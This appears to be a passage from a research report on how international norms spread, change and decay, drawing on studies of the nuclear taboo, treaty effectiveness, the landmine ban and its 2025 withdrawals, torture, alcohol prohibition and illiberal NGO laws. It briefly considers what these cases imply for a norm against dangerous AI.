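Experiments can separate these reasons, at least among ordinary people. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. When the two were equally likely to succeed, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one only 45%, just over half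 preferred the nuclear strike. If respondents held a taboo against using nuclear weapons, better odds of success should not have raised support so much.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) adapted Truman's 1945 dilemma to a war in which Iran has attacked an American warship and an American invasion has stalled. The president can push on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by attacking Mashhad, its second-largest city. About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% preferred one that would kill two million. Close to 60% would have approved if the president had ordered either strike. Among those who supported the strike, 84% blamed Iran's leaders, according to Washington Monthly.

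Another group in the Iran experiment read about a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000 people in Mashhad. About 67% preferred it to continuing the invasion, 11 percentage points more than preferred the nuclear strike. That gap is the experiment's closest measure of the nuclear taboo itself. It suggests that the taboo exists but is small, and that it is separate from the larger problem of low regard for foreign civilians.

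Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, which found little sign in any of the four countries that the public treated nuclear use as unconditionally forbidden. People also don't seem to hold foreign governments to a stricter standard than their own. In experiments in the United States and India that Lawfare describes, between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use against imaginary targets that had no nuclear weapons, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. This differs from the prediction in a 1950 American strategy paper, quoted in Schwartz (2024), that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while proportionately more people abroad would doubt that it was just.

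Other findings are more favorable to the taboo. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a summary by the antiwar campaign group World BEYOND War, reports a study in which vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support one. Respondents with military experience approved more of conventional strikes and less of nuclear ones. But the study concluded that the taboo, "if it exists, is fragile." Polling described on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money found that American troops and veterans were about as likely as the general public to think nuclear attacks on populated areas unlawful. They trusted the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons even less than the public did. Their views may matter more than most people's, since some of them would have to carry out a launch order.

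The newest study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that vary the Iran scenario and look at political identity, gender and the desire to punish. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. Answers depend heavily on the situation and the person, and the study warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis.

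These surveys bear only indirectly on Tannenwald's argument, because presidents, not the public, decide on nuclear strikes. Respondents risk nothing by their answers and have minutes to think. They read a scenario in which someone has already proposed a nuclear strike, whereas an effective taboo might keep advisers from proposing one. In a real crisis they would also hear generals, allies and former officials argue against it, but the fictional Joint Chiefs in the Iran experiment offered no opinion. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the evidence for weak public norms impressive but contested, and objects to the theory behind it. The experiments do undermine one version of the taboo, in which leaders hold back because voters would be horrified. If a president used the bomb to save American soldiers, much of the public would probably approve, at least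 at first.

### Using the bomb and owning it

The nuclear taboo covers the use of nuclear weapons, but building and possessing them has never carried the same stigma. Nine countries have them, and most of their governments describe them as a source of security or pride. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 recognises five states as nuclear powers and is meant to keep all others from acquiring the weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a public willingness to use them despite the taboo, so a government can observe the taboo for decades while spending heavily on its arsenal.

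States have sometimes extended a norm against using a weapon to cover possessing it, but slowly. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925. Treaties against producing and stockpiling them followed 47 years later for biological weapons (1972) and 68 years later for chemical weapons (1993). Scharre and Lamberth think the later, broader bans were wise, since armies might have shown more restraint in the world wars if they had not had the weapons available.

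For nuclear weapons, the equivalent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which more than a hundred governments adopted in 2017 with the open aim of stigmatizing possession. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Public opposition has had more success against neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing. After an outcry in the late 1970s, the United States gave up its plan to deploy them in Europe, but it later built some and stored them at home.

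The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done more than stigma to limit possession of nuclear weapons. When it came into force, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades. The treaty has worked partly because nuclear weapons are hard to build and because it gives its members access to civilian nuclear power. In several countries, American protection or pressure also helped. Some governments surely came to think that respectable states do not build the bomb, but many of them relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection when they reached that view, so it did not amount to shame about the weapons themselves.

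A norm against dangerous AI would have to apply to developing it, so the struggle over possessing nuclear weapons is a closer precedent than the norm against using them. The critical states in that struggle, those that already had the weapons, have mostly exempted themselves.

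## Do adopted norms change behaviour, and do they last?

A government may join a treaty and change nothing, or join because it was going to change anyway, so the number of members is poor evidence that a norm works. The broadest test of treaties' effects, which appeared in 2022, took ten years and was led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian professor of global health and law. He describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically.

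The team kept only studies of treaties between more than two countries. The studies measured very different outcomes, such as child labour and migration, so the team converted the results to Z-statistics to put them on one scale, then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. The team had published its plan beforehand, as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

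Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effects from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lowered trade barriers, was associated with a decrease in child labour.

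Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for campaigners who rely on stigma, because they use oversight and transparency to find violations to publicise. The original study plan listed "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines, but the enforcement result doesn't show that shame works without material penalties.

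Treaties' effects were largest when studies measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments change through the social process of negotiating and signing, much as Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle would predict. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties when they were already changing their policies for other reasons.

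### Objections to the treaty study

The best-known objection to studies of this kind is that countries choose which treaties to join. Yonatan Lupu argued that this choice, rather than signing itself, probably explains the odd finding that governments that sign human rights treaties commit more abuses than others. According to Washington Monthly, he applied to states a method that scholars of Congress use to estimate legislators' political positions. Lupu was not replying to Hoffman's team, but his argument applies to many of the studies the team pooled. Because researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* recommends experiments as a supplement.

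The effect of the Convention on the Rights of the Child is especially hard to measure because every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it, which leaves almost no countries for comparison. Researchers can compare countries that ratified early with those that ratified late, but whatever led some countries to ratify early may also have affected how they treated children.

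The scale may also favour trade treaties. A Z-statistic normally divides an estimate by its standard error, which measures its uncertainty. Suppose one treaty raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, and another cut torture by 20%, with a standard error of 20 points. The first scores 4 and the second scores 1, although the second may have done far more good. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers on arms control may have a few dozen cases. Unless the pooling corrected for this, some of the gap between trade treaties and the rest comes from better data.

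The titles of both summaries overstate the evidence. Researchers have not evaluated a random sample of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in the text that many treaties either did not work or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. The synthesis is a good reason not to assume that a treaty works, but weak evidence that any particular treaty failed.

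### Torture after 2001

Even a norm that clearly restrains governments may not last. McKeown's example of norm regress was torture, and the American record shows how officials can undo a norm without openly rejecting it. In an August 2002 memo, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA waterboarded one prisoner at least 83 times that month. The memo leaked in 2004, and the government withdrew it. In 2006, President Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret prisons and defended its interrogation methods, but still insisted that the United States did not torture.

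The process McKeown describes starts with a norm that people take for granted. Officials revise it in their policies and practices and defend the revision in public. If the public goes along, the norm loses legitimacy at home. McKeown thought that the norm against torture had reached this point in the United States, and that further torture by liberal states might well cause a similar crisis for the international norm.

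McKeown saw the Bush administration as a norm entrepreneur working against the norm prohibiting torture. Landmine campaigners had turned a security issue into a humanitarian one, and McKeown argued that Bush's officials had turned torture from a humanitarian issue into a security one. Carpenter liked this comparison when she reviewed the article on Duck of Minerva, but she was not convinced that the international norm was in trouble. McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, and Carpenter thought other governments' reactions would be better evidence. She also questioned whether a norm suffers most when a state with moral authority breaks it, since the state might lose its moral authority while the norm remains unharmed.

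Carpenter concluded that activists may do harm by forcing a government to state its policy, if openly claiming a right to violate a norm damages the norm more than violating it and denying it. Her example was the pressure on the Obama administration to explain its killing of terrorism suspects. But secrecy also protects abuses. The government withdrew its legal advice on torture only after the public had seen it.

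The later record suggests that the norm against torture partly recovered. Obama banned the CIA's methods in January 2009, and Congress put limits on interrogation into law in 2015. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding, but did not bring it back in his first term. But the United States never tried the senior officials who had approved the programme, so a future president would know that officials had once revised the norm and escaped punishment.

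### Dead, or only changed?

Percy and Sandholtz reject the idea that norms like this one are dying. They look at the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and at the requirement to declare war. Other scholars had pronounced all four dead or dying, but Percy and Sandholtz argue that none disappeared. They say norms become obsolete when they no longer matter to the people who live under them. Other norms may replace them, or governments may modify them by adding exceptions or extending them to new conduct. In their view, a norm dies completely only when the area of life it regulated also vanishes.

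Percy and Sandholtz blame two habits for the mistaken diagnoses. Researchers study norms one at a time, although each belongs to a larger structure of rules that helps it recover, and they treat compliance as the main sign of a norm's health. Governments abandoned the submarine rule, for example, almost at once in the Second World War, and every major navy broke it. But it was still law in 1946, when the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it. The judges did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and Americans had also sunk ships on sight.

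Declarations of war show how one norm can decline because others succeed. The United States last declared war in 1942, but it has fought many wars since. Tanisha Fazal argued in 2012 that states stopped declaring war because governments had agreed on so many laws about how to fight, and formally admitting to being at war would have made those laws harder to avoid. The UN Charter requires governments to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. These reports could count as a replacement for declarations of war, but they don't warn the enemy.

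Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn wrote in 2012 about the decline of the norms against mercenaries and submarine warfare. Broadly, they argue that a norm decays when some states break it and nobody punishes them, because others then have less reason to comply. They expect faster decay when the norm is precise and circumstances are changing quickly. A vague norm tends to erode gradually because governments can keep reinterpreting it. Their explanation does not require a rival norm or a campaign against the old one, so it covers cases that McKeown's does not.

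Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann (2020) look instead at what governments argue about. In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case. Such disputes are common and may strengthen the norm by clarifying it. Disputes over validity, in which governments deny that the norm should bind anyone, are more dangerous to it. The torture memo is a hard case for this distinction because it accepted the ban and disputed only the meaning of "torture", but defined the word so narrowly that the ban would have covered very little.

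Most of the disagreement about norm death is about what counts as death. Percy and Sandholtz take it to mean that a norm has ceased "to exist in any form", a standard almost no norm could meet. McKeown used "the death of norms" for a process in which a norm loses legitimacy and people can no longer rely on it. In the United States in 2003, the norm against torture could have been modified but still alive by the first definition and dying by the second. The choice of definition would have made no practical difference to a prisoner in a CIA cell.

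They do disagree on one factual question, whether damaged norms usually recover. Percy and Sandholtz deliberately chose norms that others considered dead and found that each still exists in some form, which is reasonable evidence that norms rarely disappear entirely. But four cases can't show how often a weakened norm starts to influence behaviour again, and nobody has followed a large set of weakened norms to find out. The submarine rule is still law, but the next big naval war would be the first real test of whether navies obey it.

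### From a pledge to a destroyed mine

Landmines are the best case for studying both effects and decay, because Finnemore and Sikkink used them as a model of a norm cascade. They write that 60 states, about a third of the world's total, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and that 124 states ratified the treaty that December. The second figure must refer to signatures, since Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Canada ratified it on the first day, but most governments took longer. The treaty needed forty ratifications and did not take effect until March 1999. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in 2012.

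The cascade was also fast partly because there was a deadline for signing. Global Rift recounts that in October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other countries to have a ban ready for signature in Ottawa by December 1997. Many governments were therefore bound to sign in the same week, whether or not they were influencing one another. Setting the deadline was clever norm entrepreneurship, but it makes the sudden jump in signatures weaker evidence of a tipping point than it looks.

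The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their land. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign that won the ban, reports that 94 member states have destroyed their stockpiles, which held over 55 million mines. Greece missed its stockpile deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its own in 2010, and both still have stockpiled mines.

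Destroying a stockpile costs money and is hard to reverse, so it is much better evidence of a change in behaviour than a signature. Some armies would have scrapped old mines without the treaty, but 94 countries probably would not have destroyed nearly all of theirs. Many were also giving up a weapon they did not expect to need. The ICRC questions whether mines have much military use. Iraq laid nearly nine million in 1991, hoping to hold up its enemies for days, but they got through in hours.

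Clearing land has gone more slowly. Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. But according to Landmine Monitor, only five members finished between 2014 and 2025, and of the 32 other members that still had clearance deadlines, 26 had been at work for twenty years or more. These delays need not mean that governments reject the norm, because clearing mines is dangerous and expensive.

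The ban's effect on countries outside it is harder to determine. India and Pakistan mined their border on a large scale in 2001 and 2002, and Myanmar's army has used mines throughout, so Global Rift is too generous when it says that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. The claim fits the United States better, since it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot be the whole reason for its restraint. In late 2024, the United States announced two shipments of these mines to Ukraine.

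If the stigma restrained some non-members, comparing members with non-members would underestimate the norm's effect, so Hoffman's method could miss some of the ban's success.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10% more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement by the mine-clearance charity MAG. These figures are a poor test of compliance with the mine ban treaty, because about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes Syria's increase to civilians returning home after the Assad government fell. The totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and by bombs that armed groups made themselves.

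### Five countries leave

No country had left the landmine treaty before five members gave notice in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines: Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) lists the dates of notice. Withdrawal takes effect six months later, which gives the departure dates below.

| | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
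| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine extensively since invading in 2022. According to ABC News, they cited the "security situation in our region". Their governments evidently expected little shame at home. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, and the decision did not depend on an illiberal movement.

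Ukraine cannot leave the mine ban treaty during its war with Russia, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends must stay in until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. ABC News reports that, according to Landmine Monitor, both Russia and Ukraine have been using mines.

Only 3% of the treaty's members have left. It had 166 members in December 2025 and has 162 a year later, because five members withdrew and Lebanon joined. The spread of violations that Panke and Petersohn describe has not reached most of the world. But most of the remaining members give up little by keeping the ban, because they don't expect anyone to invade them.

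The eight members that shared a land border with Russia at the start of 2025 faced a harder test. Five left, Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty, and only Norway and Belarus, Russia's ally, stayed in. Norway had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, so its commitment to the norm may have been deeper than its neighbours', but it also has a much shorter border with Russia than Finland does.

The five governments that withdrew argued that a country next to Russia needs mines, not that mines are harmless or that everyone should have them. Because the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", claiming an exception for dangerous circumstances rejects its central rule, even though it resembles a dispute over application. An absolute ban is easier to understand and makes the weapon easier to stigmatize, as the comparison of weapons treaties showed, but a member that feels threatened and wants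 mines can lawfully have them only by leaving.

Percy and Sandholtz expect the larger structure of rules around a norm to protect it, but that may not have happened here. Lithuania left the treaty against cluster munitions in March 2025, before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty. Related norms can support one another, but a government that has faced few consequences for abandoning one may find it easier to abandon the next.

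The ban still has some effect on the countries that left. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines, so either country would now have to make or buy new ones to mine its border. Global Rift reports that the NATO members on Russia's border are planning to lay mines again. If they wait for an invasion before laying them, the norm will still have some influence on governments that have formally rejected it.

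## How do harmful and illiberal norms spread?

Campaigners can persuade people of a bad idea, governments can copy a repressive law, and pressure to conform supports cruel customs as well as kind ones. *Rogue States as Norm Entrepreneurs* (Wunderlich 2020) quotes the law professor Rosa Ehrenreich Brooks, who counted Hitler and Osama bin Laden as norm entrepreneurs alongside Nelson Mandela. Scholars accused of "nice norm bias" had mostly left out promoters of harmful norms.

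An illiberal norm is one that justifies restricting civil liberties, political opposition or equal rights. A norm can also be harmful without being illiberal, and the people who promote such norms often mean well.

### Ten countries go dry

The temperance campaign spread internationally, although Finnemore and Sikkink used it as an example of a norm that never tipped. In *The Political Power of Bad Ideas* (2010), Mark Lawrence Schrad counts ten countries, along with numerous colonies, that enacted alcohol prohibition in the early twentieth century. Russia stopped the sale of vodka in 1914, Iceland's ban took effect in 1915, and Finland and the United States followed in 1919 and 1920. All ten countries later abandoned prohibition.

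The temperance campaigners were textbook norm entrepreneurs. They worried about men who spent their wages on drink and beat their wives, and they built international organisations in response. The best known, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, also campaigned for women's suffrage. Kate Sheppard ran its suffrage campaign in New Zealand, which in 1893 became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Much the same petitions and speaking tours helped to spread both women's suffrage, which lasted, and prohibition, which collapsed within a generation.

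Schrad asks why so many governments adopted prohibition, which he considers a bad policy. He argues that an international movement spread the idea between countries, and that national institutions determined what became of it. He compares the United States, Russia and Sweden. Nicholas II could impose prohibition on Russia more or less by himself, even though vodka supplied roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. American campaigners won over one state after another before they got a constitutional amendment. A very strong temperance movement was evidently not enough in Sweden, which rationed alcohol instead and where voters narrowly rejected prohibition in a 1922 referendum.

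The First World War makes it harder to say how much the movement achieved. Most of the bans date from 1914 to 1920, when governments wanted to save grain and keep soldiers and munitions workers sober. A shock that hits many countries at once can produce a wave of similar laws even if no government pays attention to the others. But decades of campaigning, rather than the war, probably explain why so many politicians already thought of prohibition as the remedy.

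Outside pressure also helped to end prohibition. Spain threatened to stop buying Icelandic fish unless Iceland allowed imports of Spanish wine, and Iceland agreed in 1922.

### Laws that travel between neighbours

The best statistical evidence on how illiberal rules spread concerns laws restricting non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which scholars credit with spreading liberal norms. In *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020) recorded which of eleven kinds of legal restriction each of 96 countries had from 1992 to 2016. They excluded arrests and harassment because governments can deny those but must pass laws in public.

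Restrictions were fairly rare for most of the 1990s and started to climb in 1997. By 2016, autocracies and hybrid regimes (which mix elections with authoritarian rule) had at least four times as many as in 1992. The average for democracies in the sample rose from 0.47 to 1.47. Governments preferred restrictions that looked like paperwork. In 61% of the countries, the law made registration burdensome, for example by leaving the requirements vague, while only 6% banned foreign funding completely.

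Governments do not seem to have been simply reacting to the growing number of NGOs. Restrictions kept rising after that growth had levelled off, and countries where NGOs were multiplying faster had slightly fewer restrictions.

Glasius and colleagues tested two other explanations. Governments might learn from threats, restricting NGOs at home as a precaution after seeing mass protests in nearby countries. Or they might learn from examples, concluding that they can restrict NGOs after seeing nearby governments do so.

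The researchers measured threats by taking the number of people at each country's largest demonstration of the year and averaging it across the region. They then looked at restrictions one year later and found no significant effect in any version of the analysis. Large strikes in nearby countries seemed to matter, but only when "nearby" meant within 950 kilometres.

The evidence for learning from examples was much stronger. If the other countries in a region averaged one more restriction, a country's own expected number the following year was about twice as high, or 50% higher with the 950-kilometre definition.

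Countries also tended to adopt the same kinds of restriction as their neighbours, though this result is less certain. The rate of adopting special registration rules for foreign-funded NGOs was an estimated 30% or so higher for every additional tenth of the region that already had them. For the two other kinds of restriction that Glasius and colleagues tested, the result depended on how they defined a region, and each estimate rests on about twenty adoptions.

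Neighbouring governments also tend to have similar histories and fears, so they may pass similar laws independently. The analysis accounts for worldwide changes from year to year, but it mostly compares countries with one another, so it can't fully separate the effect of imitation from the effect of these similarities.

The texts of the laws are more convincing. Glasius and colleagues read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa and found close resemblances to other countries' laws in 20 of them. Bahrain in 1989 and Oman in 2000 banned associations from taking foreign money and required them to get permission to send money abroad, but exempted books and leaflets. Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates later adopted the same combination. Officials in several countries are very unlikely to have thought of exempting leaflets independently. Egypt and Yemen set out the same procedure for approving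 foreign organisations' activities in five consecutive articles, with the same steps and deadlines.

Although copied clauses show where a government found its model, they don't show why it wanted one. A government that had already decided to restrict NGOs would naturally look at how others had done it.

The sample also leaves out democracies that never restricted NGOs, because the information came mostly from advocacy reports, which concentrate on countries where something has gone wrong. Glasius and colleagues acknowledge this and don't use their data to say how far restrictions have spread worldwide. Like the early researchers on landmines and suffrage, they studied something that spread, and nobody knows how many repressive laws a single government tried and its neighbours ignored.

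Great powers do not seem to have started this illiberal norm. Brazil, Russia, India and China all adopted it late, while Bangladesh, Nepal and Bolivia were among the early adopters.

### Why governments choose paperwork over police

*The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry 2022) covers all countries with at least half a million people from 1990 to 2013, so its sample isn't missing democracies. Chaudhry also finds that governments are more likely to restrict NGOs' foreign funding and political activities when more countries in their region already do so. This makes it much less likely that the regional pattern comes from one skewed sample.

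Chaudhry mainly asks why governments sometimes use laws against NGOs and sometimes violence. Violence works quickly, but it can anger the public, soldiers may refuse to take part, and officials risk prosecution. Laws take longer, but they look like ordinary regulation and attract little condemnation abroad. She therefore expected governments to meet protests with violence and to use laws against slower threats, particularly the risk of losing an election.

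The results mostly fit. Each one-point increase on a seven-point scale of electoral competition was associated with about 30% higher odds of restricting foreign funding. Protests had no clear effect on the laws she tested, but each additional protest was associated with about 4% more allegations that state agents had abused dissidents.

Glasius and colleagues found that neighbours' laws predicted restrictions on NGOs better than neighbours' protests did. This suggests that imitation mattered more than threats, but it does not show that fear was unimportant. The study looked for a response one year after protests abroad, whereas several post-Soviet governments alarmed by the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005 restricted NGOs mostly after the wave had passed. More importantly, the study did not measure how close a government was to losing an election.

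Chaudhry's argument also implies that a liberal norm against political violence may have helped an illiberal practice to spread. Violence has become riskier partly because courts have prosecuted more officials for it since the 1980s, and this may have pushed governments towards legislation.

In Chaudhry's data, countries that depended heavily on Western aid were less likely to restrict foreign funding. Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a bill modelled on Russia's "foreign agent" law in 2016, when some legislators said openly that the country needed the money, but it passed a similar law in 2024.

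The legislators of 2016 may have worried too much. *Pushing Back or Backing Down?* (Right, Springman and Wibbels 2025) examines aid from nineteen donors to 110 countries between 2005 and 2019. After a country passed a restrictive NGO law, the donors most committed to promoting democracy cut their democracy aid to it by about 70%, or $3.3 million a year for the average donor and recipient. They did not consistently cut economic aid, and other donors barely reacted. The cuts fell mostly on money the government objected to, which went to NGOs and other channels outside its control, while democracy aid that went through the government did not fall.

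Earlier researchers treated falling aid as a penalty for repression. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* (2025) also reports that aid from individual governments often falls after laws restricting NGOs, while aid from multilateral agencies stays stable. But if Right and colleagues are correct about who loses the money, a neighbouring government would learn that restricting NGOs costs a government little. That could be one reason the laws spread, though nobody has shown that governments follow each other's aid budgets this closely.

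### A norm, or just a useful law?

A norm has to carry a sense of "ought", which the laws restricting NGOs mostly lack. Nobody shames a government for leaving its NGOs alone, and few governments claim a duty to restrict them. A government that copies another country's clauses because they are convenient is not following a norm.

Glasius and colleagues decline to separate self-interest from beliefs about what is appropriate, because both would lead a government to the same law. They argue that governments have gradually changed their minds about how far they can legitimately go, which is a claim about permission rather than duty. A permission can be part of a norm, but the evidence for it should come from what governments say when others criticise them. For example, Russian officials defended the 2012 foreign agent law by comparing it with an American law of 1938. The comparison was misleading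 because the American law covers people who act on behalf of a foreign principal, while Russia's applied to groups that only received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. Still, the officials evidently thought that precedent would help them.

One example is weak evidence, and Glasius and colleagues studied the laws themselves, not how governments defended them. The safest conclusion is that the liberal norm of free association has weakened and that governments have copied a useful technique from each other. Prohibition is a much clearer case of a norm, because its supporters thought that selling alcohol was wrong and said so constantly.

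### Censorship as information security

Internet control is closer to a true norm than the NGO laws are, because Russia and China have argued publicly that states ought to control the internet. Flonk (2021), in *Content control contestations*, analysed 152 documents from 2009 to 2019 to see how they argued this. The two governments usually called their cause "information security", a term broad enough to cover both computer crime and political dissent.

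Flonk distinguished between socialization, such as praise, training and joint exercises, and persuasion by argument. Socialization was used in 63% of the relevant passages from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, while persuasion was used in 80% of those from the United Nations. Officials also changed their arguments to suit the audience. They talked about preventing another Arab Spring among allies, but at the UN they talked about terrorism and cybercrime, which democracies also wanted to fight.

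Russia and China built support in stages, much as landmine campaigners did. In 2011, they and two other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, proposed a code of conduct to the UN General Assembly. It asked states to help restrict information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism or undermined other countries' stability. In 2015, all six members proposed a revised version. Neither version won general support. Russia did better with a cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, although Western governments had narrowed the text considerably.

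Flonk's documents show what Russia and China said, but they don't show whether it persuaded anyone. The other governments in these alliances presumably wanted to control the internet anyway.

Flonk found no naming and shaming in official statements at international meetings, and suggests that it is poorly suited to spreading illiberal norms. It is awkward to shame a country for allowing free speech, and a government that tried would draw attention to its own censorship. If Flonk is right, people who rely on stigma would have a major tool that their opponents lack. But statements at international meetings are a poor place to look for shaming, because they can miss stigma that a government directs at its own citizens. Russia's 2012 law, for example, forced NGOs to call themselves foreign agents, a term that Chaudhry says the government intended as a stigma.

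Authoritarian governments also shame other states when a norm suits them. Iran, the main case in Wunderlich's book, has repeatedly condemned the nuclear powers for failing to disarm.

### When a campaign creates its opposite

Private activists promote rival norms too. Clifford Bob's *The Global Right Wing* (2012) follows the international fights over gun control and gay rights. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, joined shooting groups from other countries in an organisation that lobbied the UN. The association also advised Brazilians who opposed a ban on gun sales, which voters rejected by almost two to one in 2005. Conservative Christians opposed gay rights at the UN alongside Muslim governments with whom they agreed on little else. Both movements appealed to rights, the gun groups to self-defence and the religious conservatives to religious freedom.

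Bob objects to studying one network at a time, because rival networks spend much of their effort blocking each other. They may end up with an agreement that contains almost nothing, or with no agreement. A researcher who looked only at the gun control campaign might blame its failure on poor organisation when its opponents had been better organised.

In a 2015 article on sexuality and human rights, Jonathan Symons and Dennis Altman argue that pressure to conform can produce norm polarization, in which rival groups of states form around opposing norms. In the life cycle model, the same pressure leads holdouts to adopt the norm. Governments care most about the opinion of states they identify with, so once a norm becomes a mark of belonging to one group, leaders in another can gain standing by rejecting it. Pressure within each group then pushes the two further apart.

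The UN record fits this description fairly well. In December 2008, 66 countries supported a statement on human rights and sexual orientation at the General Assembly, and nearly 60 backed a counter-statement that Syria read out. The following year, Russia won a resolution on "traditional values" in the Human Rights Council. In 2011, Britain's prime minister suggested that countries receiving aid should respect gay rights, and Ghana's president replied that he would never legalise homosexuality.

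Many of these countries had punished homosexuality for decades, often under laws that Britain had imposed as a colonial power. The campaign for gay rights gave their governments a reason to defend such laws together and in public, as a matter of principle, though it did not create the hostility. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the campaign, since some leaders had domestic reasons to look for a scapegoat. The campaign continued despite the polarization. The Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on sexual orientation in 2011, by 23 votes to 19, and in 2016 it appointed an expert to monitor violence and discrimination.

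A campaign seems most likely to strengthen a rival norm when it comes mostly from one bloc and penalizes refusal. A campaign of this kind against dangerous AI could strengthen a norm of racing ahead.

### Harmful according to whom?

Wunderlich points out that labels such as "positive" and "negative" always reflect the observer's point of view. Without such labels, though, scholars could not study whether harmful norms spread differently from good ones.

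A study can avoid most of the difficulty by treating what a rule says, what it does and whether it is justified as separate questions. Glasius and colleagues call a law illiberal if it obstructs freedom of association. They left out laws that only required NGOs to register or disclose their funding, because those regulate NGOs without necessarily hampering them. People with opposite politics could apply this definition and mostly agree, although they would have to argue about what counts as burdensome. The definition also has to apply to every country. The United States appears in the data because it has special registration rules for some foreign-funded NGOs, and Flonk's definition of content control covers German limits on hate speech as well as Chinese censorship.

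Consequences are a separate question. Right and colleagues report that after Ethiopia passed a severe NGO law in 2009, only twelve or thirteen of 125 local human rights and democracy groups managed to register again. Someone who thinks foreign money corrupts politics can accept that the law was illiberal and closed most of these groups, and still approve of it.

Prohibition shows why it is worth keeping the questions separate. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that Americans' drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level and then recovered to 60 or 70%. Prohibition also enriched gangsters and led people to drink poisonous industrial alcohol, so whether it did more harm than good depends on how one weighs these effects against the reduction in drinking. Schrad later became much more sympathetic to the prohibitionists. His *Smashing the Liquor Machine*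 (2021) presents many of them as reformers fighting a trade that exploited the poor and colonised peoples. If he had chosen his cases in 2010 by asking which campaigns were bad, he might have chosen different ones in 2021.

### Liberal norms with fewer backers

Illiberal norms may also spread because opposition to them has weakened. In *The End of Autocratic Norm Adaptation?*, Bush, Donno and colleagues describe how the second Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development and the State Department's democracy programmes. Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain have also reduced their aid for better governance. In January 2026, President Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends free expression on the internet.

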